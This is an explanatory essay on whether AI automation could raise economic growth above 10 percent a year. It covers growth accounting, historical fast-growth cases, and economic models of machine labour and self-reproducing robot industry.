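# Could AI push economic growth above 10 percent a year, and what physical limits would it meet?

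## What double-digit growth means and when it has happened

Economic growth is the yearly increase in what an economy produces. In rich countries it has long been about 2 percent a year. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and some economists, expect AI and robots to raise it to 10 percent or more by doing work that now needs people. Many other economists expect 5 percent at most over the next 10 to 15 years. Others think physical inputs such as electricity, chips and metals will determine how fast the economy grows, however capable the software becomes. All of them rely on the same arithmetic, the same equation, and the same short list of times and places where output grew by 10 percent or more a year.

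### The arithmetic

"Double-digit growth" here means growth in total real gross domestic product (GDP) of 10 percent a year or more. GDP, the usual measure of output, counts value added, which the OECD's *Irish GDP up by 26 per cent in 2015* (2016) describes as total output less the goods and services used to make it. A loaf of bread adds its price minus the price of the flour, since the miller's output already includes the flour. Real GDP leaves out inflation, so it rises only when the economy produces more things or better ones. GDP per capita divides the total by the population. In the United States, total real GDP grew by 3.1 percent a year between 1947 and 2025, according to FRED's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)*, while real GDP per capita grew by about 2 percent, with population growth making up the difference.

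Growth compounds, so small differences in the annual rate become very large differences in the size of an economy over time. The doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of one plus the growth rate. For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives nearly the same answer.

| Growth per year | Same growth as a continuous rate | Doubling time | Output after 25 years |
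|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.98% | 35 years | 1.6 times today's |
| 5% | 4.88% | 14.2 years | 3.4 times |
| 10% | 9.53% | 7.3 years | 10.8 times |
| 30% | 26.2% | 2.6 years | 706 times |

Many papers quote continuous growth rates, like those in the table, without saying so. An annual rate compares this year's output with last year's. A continuous (or logarithmic) rate treats growth as happening at every instant, like interest that a bank adds every second. Economists like continuous rates because, when output is the product of several things, its growth rate is exactly the sum of theirs. The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of one plus the annual rate, and subtracting one from *e* raised to the continuous rate gives the annual rate. The two are nearly equal at 2 percent but differ widely at high rates. For example, Charles Jones's *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023) puts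 the growth of chip density, which doubled every two years, at 35 percent a year. That is a continuous rate, and the equivalent annual rate is 41 percent.

Quarterly figures can also mislead. US statisticians publish them at an annual rate, which is how much output would grow in a year if it kept growing at that quarter's pace. A 2.4 percent rise in output in one quarter is therefore reported in the news as 10 percent growth.

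### Where growth comes from

Growth accounting splits the growth of output into the contributions of its inputs. The simplest version uses the equation

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

Y is real GDP. K is capital, the stock of machines, buildings and other equipment. L is labour, the number of workers or the hours they work. The exponent *a* lies between zero and one and measures how strongly output responds to capital; economists usually put it near one third. A is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets per unit of its measured inputs combined. Economists can't observe A directly, so they estimate its growth as the output growth left over after accounting for capital and labour. This remainder includes the effects of new technology and better management, as well as measurement errors.

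Doubling K and L together doubles Y, because a second copy of the economy would produce as much as the first. Doubling K alone, which gives the same workforce twice the machines, raises output by only 26 percent if *a* is one third. Raising output by another 26 percent requires doubling K again, which means adding twice as many machines as the first time. Doubling output this way takes eight times the original capital. Economists call this diminishing returns. For example, a worker gains a lot from a first computer but rather little from a third.

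If a country tried to grow by 10 percent a year by adding only machines and other capital, with the same workers and methods, its capital would have to grow by 33 percent a year. In the United States, all capital, including houses and public works, is worth about three years of output, according to *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015). Increasing it by a third would cost roughly a full year's GDP, leaving nothing for consumption or for replacing worn-out capital, and the cost would be higher the following year.

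This limit doesn't apply to ideas. Jones, following the economist Paul Romer, explains that a million workers need a million computers because only one person can use each at a time, whereas any number of people can use a new vaccine design or algorithm at once. An idea therefore raises A for everybody. This fits the US record, in which output per hour in private business grew by 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013. Jones (2015) attributes 2.0 percentage points of that to productivity, 0.3 to a better educated and otherwise changed workforce, and only 0.1 to more capital per unit of output. When better technology made machines worth buying, his method attributes the resulting growth to productivity. The textbook method would attribute more of the growth to capital, but firms would still have bought those machines because of new ideas.

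A frontier economy is one that already uses the best available methods. If its workforce is fixed and its capital grows as fast as output, the equation implies that productivity (A) must rise by about 6.5 percent a year for output to grow by 10 percent. In US private business, productivity has risen by 0.6 percent a year since 2003, according to figures in Jones (2023). It would have to grow about ten times faster, unless machines could do the work of labor (L) as well as that of capital (K).

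### The record at the frontier

American output per head has grown steadily at close to 2 percent a year for about 150 years, from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014 in constant prices. Jones (2015) finds that growth averaged 1.76 percent a year between 1870 and 1929 and 2.23 percent between 1929 and 2007, and that it reached only 2.55 percent even in the boom of 1995 to 2001.

Growth in single years has varied much more. In the official series for 1930 to 2024, which DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)* reproduces, total output grew by more than 10 percent only in 1934, 1936, 1941, 1942 and 1943. The fastest growth since 1951 was 7.2 percent, in 1984. The growth in 1934 and 1936 was a rebound from the Great Depression, and output in 1936 had only just regained its 1929 level.

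The war years are a more serious precedent. Output rose by 17.7 percent in 1941, 18.9 percent in 1942 and 17.0 percent in 1943, a total of 64 percent in three years, in what was already the world's leading industrial economy. The government required manufacturers to convert their plants, and the BEA's *SCB Centennial Poster 1940s* records that they had built 86,000 aircraft and 19 million tons of ships by 1943. So a frontier economy can expand physical production at well over 10 percent a year when one buyer wants the output at almost any price.

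The wartime boom, though, began with a lot of slack. Unemployment was 14.6 percent in 1940, on the standard measure cited in Higgs's *Wartime Prosperity*. Most of the additional workers were women who had not previously held jobs, and an economy can bring idle people into work only once. Output fell by 13 percent between 1944 and 1947 as the orders stopped. Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, argues that mass-producing munitions had little relevance for later growth, since nobody would ever want that mix of goods again. From the 1929 peak to 1950, a period that includes the slump, the war and its aftermath, growth averaged 3.5 percent a year.

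### Catch-up growth

Long runs of fast growth have come almost entirely from poorer countries adopting methods that richer ones already used. *The Growth Report* counts 13 economies that have averaged growth of 7 percent or more a year for at least 25 years since 1950. A similar list in a Hoover Institution article has 11 economies, of which China grew the fastest. Eight of the 11 are Asian, including China, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan.

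Fewer economies have sustained growth of 10 percent. Werker (2012) looked for those that averaged at least 10 percent a year over eight consecutive years, which more than doubles output. Japan, Singapore and Hong Kong each did so briefly near the start of their rise, and Botswana did so for much longer. South Korea did not meet this threshold and became rich on growth that seldom stayed in double digits for long.

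Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, found that abnormally fast growth rarely persists and that countries drift back towards the world average, which has been about 2 percent per head. China was the main exception, and by 2014 its run of fast growth had lasted three times as long as a typical one and was the longest on record, according to the NBER's digest of the paper.

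A country catching up has two advantages over a frontier economy. It has little capital per worker, so each new factory adds a lot, and it can raise A in the equation by copying. Studies by the economist Alwyn Young, cited in Jones (2015), found surprisingly slow productivity growth in the East Asian "miracle" economies, which suggests that they grew largely by adding capital and putting more people to work. Their history is good evidence that construction, logistics and politics need not hold every economy below 10 percent, but weak evidence that a country with nobody left to copy could invent new methods as fast.

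In their debate *The Great Inflection?*, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy disagree on how much weight to give East Asia's double-digit growth. Besiroglu cites it as a reason not to treat such rates as absurd. Clancy grants the point, but replies that few people would explain those booms by a sudden influx of intelligence into the economy, which is what AI would have to supply.

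### Two cases that mislead

Guyana has had the fastest-growing economy in the world. Its real GDP rose by an average of 47 percent a year from 2022 to 2024 (IMF, 2025), and the World Bank's *Guyana* (April 2026) estimates that it rose a further 15.4 percent in 2025. The country has 0.8 million people and began pumping oil in 2019. Oil production rose from 142 million barrels in 2023 to 225 million in 2024, and each new floating production vessel makes GDP jump. The rest of the economy has also been growing at 12 to 14 percent, helped by heavy public investment as oil money came in. This output is real, but it depends on foreign equipment, skills and customers in quantities that are large only relative to an economy as small as Guyana's. A large economy could not rely on the rest of the world to that extent, and the world as a whole has no outside suppliers or customers.

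Hardly any of Ireland's growth in 2015 was new production. The Central Statistics Office's *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016) put GDP growth at 26.3 percent, in a year when employment rose by 2.6 percent and household consumption by 4.5 percent. *Irish GDP Growth in 2015* (Khder, Montornès and Ragache, 2020) traces most of the jump to a few multinational companies that moved existing patents, software and similar assets, worth about €300 billion, into their Irish units. Profits on goods that contractors made in other countries, and that never entered Ireland, then counted as Irish value added. The OECD defended the accounting, arguing that control of the assets appeared to have moved too.

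Multinationals still distort Ireland's growth figures. In March 2026 the Central Statistics Office reported growth of 12.3 percent for 2025, which would have been double-digit growth in a rich country at peace. By July it had cut the figure to 8.0 percent, and its measure of national income that excludes most of the multinational effects grew 4.7 percent, according to *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025* (2026). AI models are also intangible assets that a company can book in one country and run in another, so national figures could jump in the same way without any increase in world output.

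### Three claims that people confuse

Somebody who predicts "growth above 10 percent" may mean a single year. The United States has had five such years since 1930, and recovery from a deep slump can be enough to produce one. A single year also changes little in the long run. If an economy grows by 12 percent once and then returns to 2 percent, it stays about 10 percent larger than it would have been. A new technology could produce one or more such jumps without changing the growth rate afterwards.

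Saying that growth will stay at 10 percent a year is a much stronger claim than saying it will reach 10 percent in a single year. A decade of 10 percent growth raises output as much as about 48 years of 2 percent growth, and after 25 years output is between six and seven times what it would have been at 2 percent. A few economies have grown this fast for eight years or more while catching up with richer ones, but no frontier economy has done so in peacetime.

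Explosive growth is faster still, and the term refers to the whole world economy. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines it as output growing by more than 30 percent a year, the threshold that much of the later literature uses. Besiroglu defines it as growth of at least ten times the past century's average rate for at least a decade, which in practice means around 20 percent a year. The world economy has never met either definition, and a forecaster can think both very unlikely while still expecting 10 percent growth.

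In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, his review of Davidson's work, the economist Benjamin Jones estimates that growth of 30 percent a year would raise incomes about 1,000-fold in 25 years (706-fold by exact compounding). American income per head today is only about 100 times the level at which people starve. Jones also rejects Davidson's historical argument that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, and might do so again. He says the ratio depends on a guess about the distant past, and that history firmly shows only a rise of about three percentage points. Davidson answers that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3 percent growth on the same grounds and would have been wrong. That is a fair reply to anyone who rules out 30 percent because it sounds absurd, but Davidson himself says it falls far short of proving such growth possible,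 and to prove that he needs to show what would cause it.

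## The case that replacing human labour removes the main limit on growth

Davidson and others propose that AI would speed up growth by letting an economy build its own workers. A country that saves more can buy more machines, but its workforce still grows only about as fast as its population. Economists call an input accumulable if investment can increase it, as with machines, power stations and computers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that labour is the only input that is both so important to output and not accumulable. AI that could do people's jobs would remove that limit. Electricity and computers did not, and growth per head in the most advanced economies stayed near 2 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think fusion power would be valuable but would not cause explosive growth either.

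The argument is simplest for full automation, where machines can do every task that production needs, including building and repairing more machines. In their survey of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek write that an economy will probably reach something like this state eventually, even if robots never become cheap. As long as somebody can build a machine that does all human work at some price, rising wages will one day make it worth buying.

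### The growth equation when machines do the work

In the production equation Y = A K^a L^(1−a), capital (K) has diminishing returns only because labour (L) is fixed. If machines can also do the work of people, investors can double both inputs, and output doubles too. The two inputs then behave like one stock of capital with constant returns.

Let K now stand for this whole stock, machine workers included. Let v be the capital-output ratio, the value of capital needed to produce one unit of yearly output. Then output is

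Y = K/v

Each year the economy saves and invests a share s of its output, while a share d of its capital wears out. So the yearly change in capital is

change in K = sY − dK

Dividing both sides by K, and writing 1/v for Y/K, gives the growth rate of capital:

g = s/v − d

Output is proportional to capital, so it also grows at the rate g. In an economy with human workers and unchanging technology, each round of investment raises v, until all saving goes into replacing worn-out machines and growth stops. With machine workers, v stays constant and growth continues at the same rate however large the economy becomes. Trammell and Korinek write the same equation with A in place of 1/v, and interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

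Constant returns don't guarantee fast growth, however. With v at 3, roughly the American ratio today, depreciation of 5 percent and saving of 20 percent, growth is 6.7 percent minus 5 percent, or 1.7 percent a year, which is slower than the United States grows now. Growth of 10 percent would require saving of 45 percent. Whether people would save that much is a separate question, but the required rate falls quickly if v does:

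| Capital-output ratio (v) | Growth with 20% saving | Saving needed for 10% growth | Saving needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7% | 45% | more than all output |
| 2 | 5% | 30% | 70% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 7.5% | 17.5% |

At 20 percent saving, v must fall to about 1.3 for the economy to grow by 10 percent a year. Today's ratio of 3 is a poor guide to v after full automation, because today people supply the labour and aren't counted as capital. After full automation, the capital stock would include the machine workers, which adds to v. But if those workers were cheap, an economy could put far more of them to work with each building and piece of equipment, and get far more output from it. Whether v ends up above or below 3 therefore depends on the price of a machine worker. Growth also depends on depreciation, which could rise because chips become obsolete much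 faster than buildings wear out. With v at 1, raising d from 5 to 15 percent cuts growth from 15 to 5 percent.

This assumes that technology stays fixed. If better designs keep lowering v, the growth rate rises every year. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

### What a machine worker would cost

Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons to expect explosive growth. The one closest to this equation is that the stock of digital workers could grow very fast. They start from Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computing operations a second. They calculate that hardware this fast would cost about $15,000 at 2023 chip prices. They then assume that AI software uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does, so $15,000 would buy the equivalent of one average American worker.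 If technology stayed constant and the economy started with a capital stock and workforce the size of America's, saving 20 percent of output would then be enough for growth of 30 percent a year, which corresponds to a v of about two thirds.

The result depends heavily on the $15,000 cost of a machine worker. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, each doubling of that cost cuts growth before depreciation by almost 40 percent. Carlsmith's higher estimates for the brain, around 10^16 operations a second, would raise the cost to $150,000 and reduce growth to about 6 percent at the same saving rate. They accept that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at current prices.

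Their figure also leaves out robot bodies. They put the cost of an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding at around $100,000. If every machine worker needed one, the cost would be $115,000 and growth would be about 7 percent by their formula, before subtracting depreciation. Many jobs need no body, though, and robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them. The price of computing has also been halving about every two and a half years, so an AI that arrives 10 or 20 years after their estimate would run on much cheaper hardware. But their 30 percent growth figure treats depreciation as negligible. If machine workers and other capital lost 30 percent of their value each year, the required saving rate would double to 40 percent. The calculation is good evidence that replacing desk workers could be cheap. It is much weaker evidence about physical work, where a better guide is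 how quickly factories and robots could produce more of themselves.

### More ideas, and a one-off jump in output

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that machine workers could do research, which would raise productivity (A) as well as K. Ideas have been getting harder to find, so productivity rises much more slowly than research effort. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the US economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that research effort must grow 1 percent a year to sustain productivity growth of 0.32 percent a year.

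Suppose a fully automated economy doubles its capital, and its research effort doubles with it. The extra capital alone doubles output. The extra research eventually raises productivity by 25 percent, since 2 to the power of 0.32 is 1.25, so output rises to 2.5 times its old level. Economists call this more-than-doubling of output increasing returns to scale. The economy now has more output to invest for each unit of capital, so its next doubling comes sooner. If *a* is the exponent on everything the economy can accumulate, and *r* is the return to research (0.32 in this example), growth keeps accelerating whenever *a* + *r* is greater than one.

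Their remaining argument does not need full automation. Suppose AI does 90 percent of tasks at almost no cost and people must do the other 10 percent. People then move to those tasks, which each get ten times as much labour as before. The abundant output of the automated tasks also makes up for some of the scarcity of the rest. How much depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. With an elasticity of 0.5, which makes replacement fairly hard, the two effects together raise output 100-fold.

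That is a single jump in the level of output, and its effect on growth depends on how long it takes. A 100-fold rise over 48 years is growth of 10 percent a year. The calculation also assumes a practically unlimited supply of machine work. If AI only increased the input to each task tenfold, output could rise no more than tenfold, even with every task automated. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the world's computers could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force. They regard this argument as the weakest of their three.

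They also consider nine objections, including regulation, and judge each one "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth, though they concede more to some than to others. For example, they think growth could well stay below 30 percent if people had to keep closely supervising unreliable AI and a quarter of tasks therefore stayed human, with an elasticity of only one third. Overall, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, provided that AI able to do nearly all work arrives. This estimate is for 30 percent growth, so their odds for 10 percent would presumably be higher.

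### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek sort economic models by what AI automates. They find that automating production raises growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone may not.

Automating research alone does little for long-run growth if people still have to make the goods. In the standard model, output per head can keep growing only if the number of potential researchers keeps growing too. Taking *r* to be one third, Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research would raise long-run growth in output per head from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, that is an increase from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

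A burst of fast growth could still occur on the way. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That stock has been doubling about every ten months. The burst might also last long enough for the virtual researchers to work out how to automate production, and the more powerful mechanism would then drive growth.

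Machines would not have to replace people everywhere, either. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build more machines without people, who are still needed to produce consumer goods and services. Capital then grows rapidly, and consumption grows at a fixed fraction of that rate. If the capital stock grew by 30 percent a year and capital's exponent in consumer production were one third, consumption would grow by about 10 percent. This fixed relationship holds only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in consumer production is exactly one. Most estimates for the economy as a whole are lower, and with a lower elasticity human labour would still limit consumption.

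The model also includes an input that nobody can accumulate, called land, which stands for all natural resources. Natural resources now receive less than 5 percent of income. If land keeps a 5 percent share and machines take over the rest, the exponent on accumulable inputs rises from about 0.33 to 0.95. In the long run, output then grows at the rate of productivity growth divided by one minus that exponent. Each percentage point of productivity growth therefore produces 20 points of output growth, compared with 1.5 now. Even the weak American productivity growth since 2003, about 0.6 percent a year, would be enough for output growth of 12 percent. This result depends heavily on land's share staying at 5 percent. If other inputs can't easily replace energy or minerals, land's share would rise as energy and minerals became scarce, and growth would slow.

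### What the models yield

Economists have built several numerical models of these mechanisms. Most give growth well above 10 percent a year, but the models' assumptions differ a lot.

The earliest such model is in the economist Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, from 2001. Hanson chose values he considered conservative: doubling every input raises output by only about 70 percent, general technology improves by 1 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. While people do most jobs, the world economy grows by 4.3 percent a year. Once computers can do people's jobs, growth rises to a continuously compounded rate of 45 percent, equivalent to 57 percent a year, and output doubles every 18 months. If people keep a small share of the jobs because customers want to be served by a human, output doubles every 27 months instead.

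Most of this growth comes from the falling price of computers. If computer prices stopped falling, Hanson's equation would give growth of 4.3 percent after the transition, the same as before it. If they halved every ten years, growth would be about 12.5 percent on the same continuous basis. Hanson assumes diminishing returns, so adding machine workers isn't enough to sustain this growth unless they also keep getting cheaper. Chips have been getting cheaper for decades, but machine workers would need bodies for physical jobs, and there is no reason to expect the price of a robot arm to halve every two years. Hanson also assumes that investors can build any amount of capital instantly and that it never wears out.

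In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task a person can. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do each one. As computing improves, AI can do more complex tasks. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, some work always remains for people, and in their "business as usual" scenario growth continues at about the pace of the past century. If there is a limit, AI can eventually do every task. In their two AGI scenarios this happens after 20 years and after 5 years, the ends of the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023.

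Once all work is automated, output (Y) is proportional to capital (K), so Y = K/v, where v is the capital needed per unit of annual output. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) reports that growth settles at 18 percent a year in the 20-year scenario. With depreciation of 5 percent, an economy could grow that fast by saving 35 percent of its output if v were 1.5. Wages collapse as full automation approaches. The model takes the pace of automation as given, so it can show what would follow from AGI but not when AGI will arrive. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals or other matter to the model, growth can end in stagnation.

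Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead makes automation depend on investment. Spending on AI buys more and better chips and better algorithms. These increase the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of AI workers, and the extra output funds more investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in GATE's standard version exceeds 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. It passes 30 percent a year when AI can do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of tasks.

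They also ran a version with three frictions, in which AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do, and workers can't switch to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. Growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive near full automation.

GATE's weak point is its estimate of investment. In the standard version, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output. The largest commitment at the time, OpenAI's Stargate project, was $500 billion. Adding the frictions lowers the figure only to about 15 percent of output, and Potlogea and Ho say they can't fully explain the gap. They also considered the model's forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

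Growth in GATE comes from adding AI workers very quickly, so an economy that invests far less would reach 30 percent automation later and would probably grow more slowly once it got there. The model doesn't treat robotics separately, although a large part of the remaining work is physical. It also leaves out general productivity growth, which would raise its results. GATE is good evidence that growth could accelerate well before AI can do everything, but its percentages are only as reliable as its account of investment.

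### When AI research speeds itself up

These results hold even if AI does not improve itself. If it does, growth could accelerate sooner and with less automation of physical work. Growth keeps accelerating when *a* + *r* is greater than one. If machines do the research but people still do much of the production, *a* is around one third, so *r* must be above two thirds. Bloom's estimate of *r* for the economy as a whole is 0.32, well below that threshold.

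But some fields have had much better returns. Trammell and Korinek put *r* above 1 for AI software and at about 5 for semiconductors, whose efficiency has grown five times as fast as the workforce researching them. Neither figure accounts for gains from progress in other fields, so both may be too high.

In the NBER working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine fields like these in one model. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, which creates a technological feedback loop. For example, better chips let software researchers run more experiments. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, even if neither would do so alone.

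They then ran a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. It starts with AI doing all software research but only 5 percent of the research in other fields, so it doesn't predict a singularity by 2032. From that starting point, the model reaches a singularity, where the growth rate becomes infinite, within six years. No real economy could do that, so the sensible reading is that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. Davidson and colleagues find that tasks AI can't yet do would not change the result if AI learns to do them fast enough.

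A newer estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves open whether AI progress would keep accelerating through better software alone, with no additional chips or human researchers. Tadepalli finds that AI would have to keep learning to do more of the research tasks, or the tasks left to people would limit progress. It would also have to get more work out of each chip, because a fixed number of chips would have to cover more and more tasks. The return on each kind of improvement must be greater than one. He estimates 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent interval for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of his simulations.

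Published estimates of efficiency progress differ tenfold, which is the largest source of uncertainty in his result. His model also leaves out the computing power needed to train models and run experiments, which could be another bottleneck. It shows acceleration in AI, not in GDP. Davidson and colleagues include more chips and research in other fields, so their feedback loop could succeed even if one confined to software failed, but it would then depend on how fast the rest of the economy could respond.

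Trammell and Korinek raise the further difficulty that research may need information that comes only from doing things in the real world, such as running factories or treating patients. If so, even a very large number of virtual researchers would eventually have to wait for the economy to produce that information.

### Whether the argument rests on a knife edge

Economists call models in which output is proportional to capital "AK models", after the equation Y = AK. Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), objects that they work only under "knife edge conditions", because the exponent on capital has to be exactly one. With a slightly lower exponent, diminishing returns eventually make growth fade, and with a slightly higher one, output becomes infinite in a finite time. Hammond considers explosive growth a trivial consequence of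 assuming that machines can make more machine workers without limit.

Erdil and Besiroglu had already answered this by pointing to research. With *r* at 0.32, growth accelerates as long as *a* is above 0.68, and they think existing estimates of returns to scale put *a* well above that. Their calculation for digital workers does not depend on research.

Whether returns to capital are exactly constant also matters much less over a few decades than over centuries. In an economy with no technical progress, a saving rate of 20 percent, depreciation of 5 percent and annual output initially equal to the capital stock, an exponent of 0.95 gives output growth of about 14 percent a year at first, and still 12 percent after the capital stock has grown tenfold. With an exponent of 0.8, growth starts at 12 percent and falls to 6 percent after the same increase in capital. Small departures from constant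 returns would therefore barely slow a generation of double-digit growth, though large ones would end it early.

Hammond objects to the 0.68 too. It is based on the assumption that research by vast numbers of AIs would bring the same rate of return as research by people has, and he expects the return to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. Bloom and colleagues found that the United States already has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per head growing at a constant rate. Hammond also argues that increasing returns in one business don't add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria may become more efficient as it grows, but at some point its customers want hamburgers, and what it learned about pizza is of limited use for making them.

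These are reasonable doubts about the research loop. Nobody has measured the returns to research at close to the scale AI might allow, and the estimate of 0.32 comes from a period when people did the research. The doubts apply less to the digital workforce, which could produce fast growth for some time with existing technology if machine workers were cheap enough.

Hammond struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 percent a year, but he expects AI to cause a temporary speed-up in growth that "could be quite dramatic". Growth of 10 percent a year for 25 years would fit that description.

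## The case that robot-built industry could double output every year or two

A fully automated economy could grow only as fast as its factories, robots and power stations could build more of themselves. Some AI developers expect this to happen very quickly. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, imagines people making the first million humanoid robots the old-fashioned way. The robots would then run the whole supply chain, from digging up minerals to driving trucks, and build more robots, chip factories and data centres. Other writers have estimated how long such an economy would take to double.

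### From directed workers to robot factories

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect three stages. AI would master desk work before physical work, so in the first stage it would direct human workers. They might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would make workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that people leaving desk jobs would double the number of manual workers. Physical output would then rise about tenfold, within a few years according to the forum version of the paper.

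This estimate is generous. It multiplies three rough guesses and assumes that there are enough existing machines for four times as much effective labour. In the textbook production equation, with capital fixed and its exponent at one third, four times the labour produces only 2.5 times the output, so total output would rise between seven and eight times. Spread over ten years, that would still be growth of 22 percent a year.

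In the next stage, robots replace the manual workers and build more robots. A large set of factories would together make every part and machine that the set contains, rather than any single robot copying itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots and other physical machines would at first double in number about once a year, and they reach this estimate in two ways.

US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce value equal to that capital. In this calculation, Davidson and Hadshar leave out the cost of labour, which is roughly half the total, but they think running factories day and night would more than make up for it. They also expect better management by AI to cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

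Davidson and Hadshar also calculate how soon a robot could pay for itself, though they trust this method less. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average pace would earn $240,000 a year, and at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would also have to build new factories, and building those in weeks would be extremely expensive, which lengthens the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. Savings on human desk work then bring it back to about one year. After all these adjustments, their appendix ends with a vaguer estimate of "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years.

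The last stage is nanotechnology, machines on the scale of atoms, which might double in days or weeks. The evidence for this is thin. Davidson and Hadshar point out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and they extrapolate the rate at which industries cut costs as they produce more. Their most aggressive extrapolation gives a doubling time of less than a second, which suggests that such trends are unreliable when extended so far.

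In the comments on the forum version, Davidson acknowledges that the analysis implicitly assumes the economy reinvests all its output. If it reinvested only 20 percent, as today, each doubling would take five times as long. Output that would have doubled in one year would instead double in five, which is still growth of about 15 percent a year, well above 10 percent.

### Turning a table of purchases into a growth rate

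Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, made a much more detailed estimate in a series of posts called *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, might give the electricity and ore that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Binder combines the tables with data on how much equipment and how many buildings each industry needs, and how quickly these wear out. From this he calculates the self-reproduction rate, or von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested everything.

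An invented economy with two industries is enough to show the method. It makes only steel and machines, needs no people, and works like this:

| | Steel mills | Machine factories |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in place | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Output per year | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Steel used per year | none | $50 billion |

The machine factories use exactly as much steel as the mills make. The stock of machines is worth $200 billion, and a tenth of it wears out each year. So $20 billion of the new machines replace old ones, and the other $80 billion increase the stock by 40 percent a year. If the two industries share the new machines equally, both grow at this rate and the steel supply always matches demand.

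The result depends on the mix of industries. Suppose the steel mills start with $150 billion of the machines and the machine factories with $50 billion. The factories can make only $50 billion of machines a year, and most of the steel has no use. After replacements, the stock of machines grows by just 15 percent a year until the economy moves enough capacity into making machines.

Running everything twice as many hours would raise growth from 40 to 90 percent, because the original $200 billion of machines would make $200 billion of new ones a year. If machines also wore out twice as fast, growth would be 80 percent. If each dollar of yearly output instead required 20 cents' worth of robots, which the machine factories also had to build, growth would fall from 40 to about 33 percent.

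Binder does the same calculation with 398 American industries. Let x be the list of their yearly outputs. On the fastest growth path, all of them grow at the same rate g, and

x = Mx + Wx + gCx

Mx is the materials and services that the industries use up, Wx is the replacement of worn-out capital, and gCx is the new capital they need to grow at the rate g. M, W and C are large tables from official statistics. A mathematical theorem guarantees that exactly one growth rate allows every industry to have a positive output, and it also gives the size each industry must have relative to the others.

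Leontief used such tables in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). That is encouraging, but the American economy changed far less in those five years than it would in Binder's calculation.

### Results for an automated American economy

Binder begins with free labour, then adds costs one at a time. The growth rates below are continuous, and each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

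| | Today's operating hours | No idle machines during existing shifts | Round the clock, with normal stoppages | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier minerals and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time after all costs | 18 months | 15 months | 14 months | 9 months |

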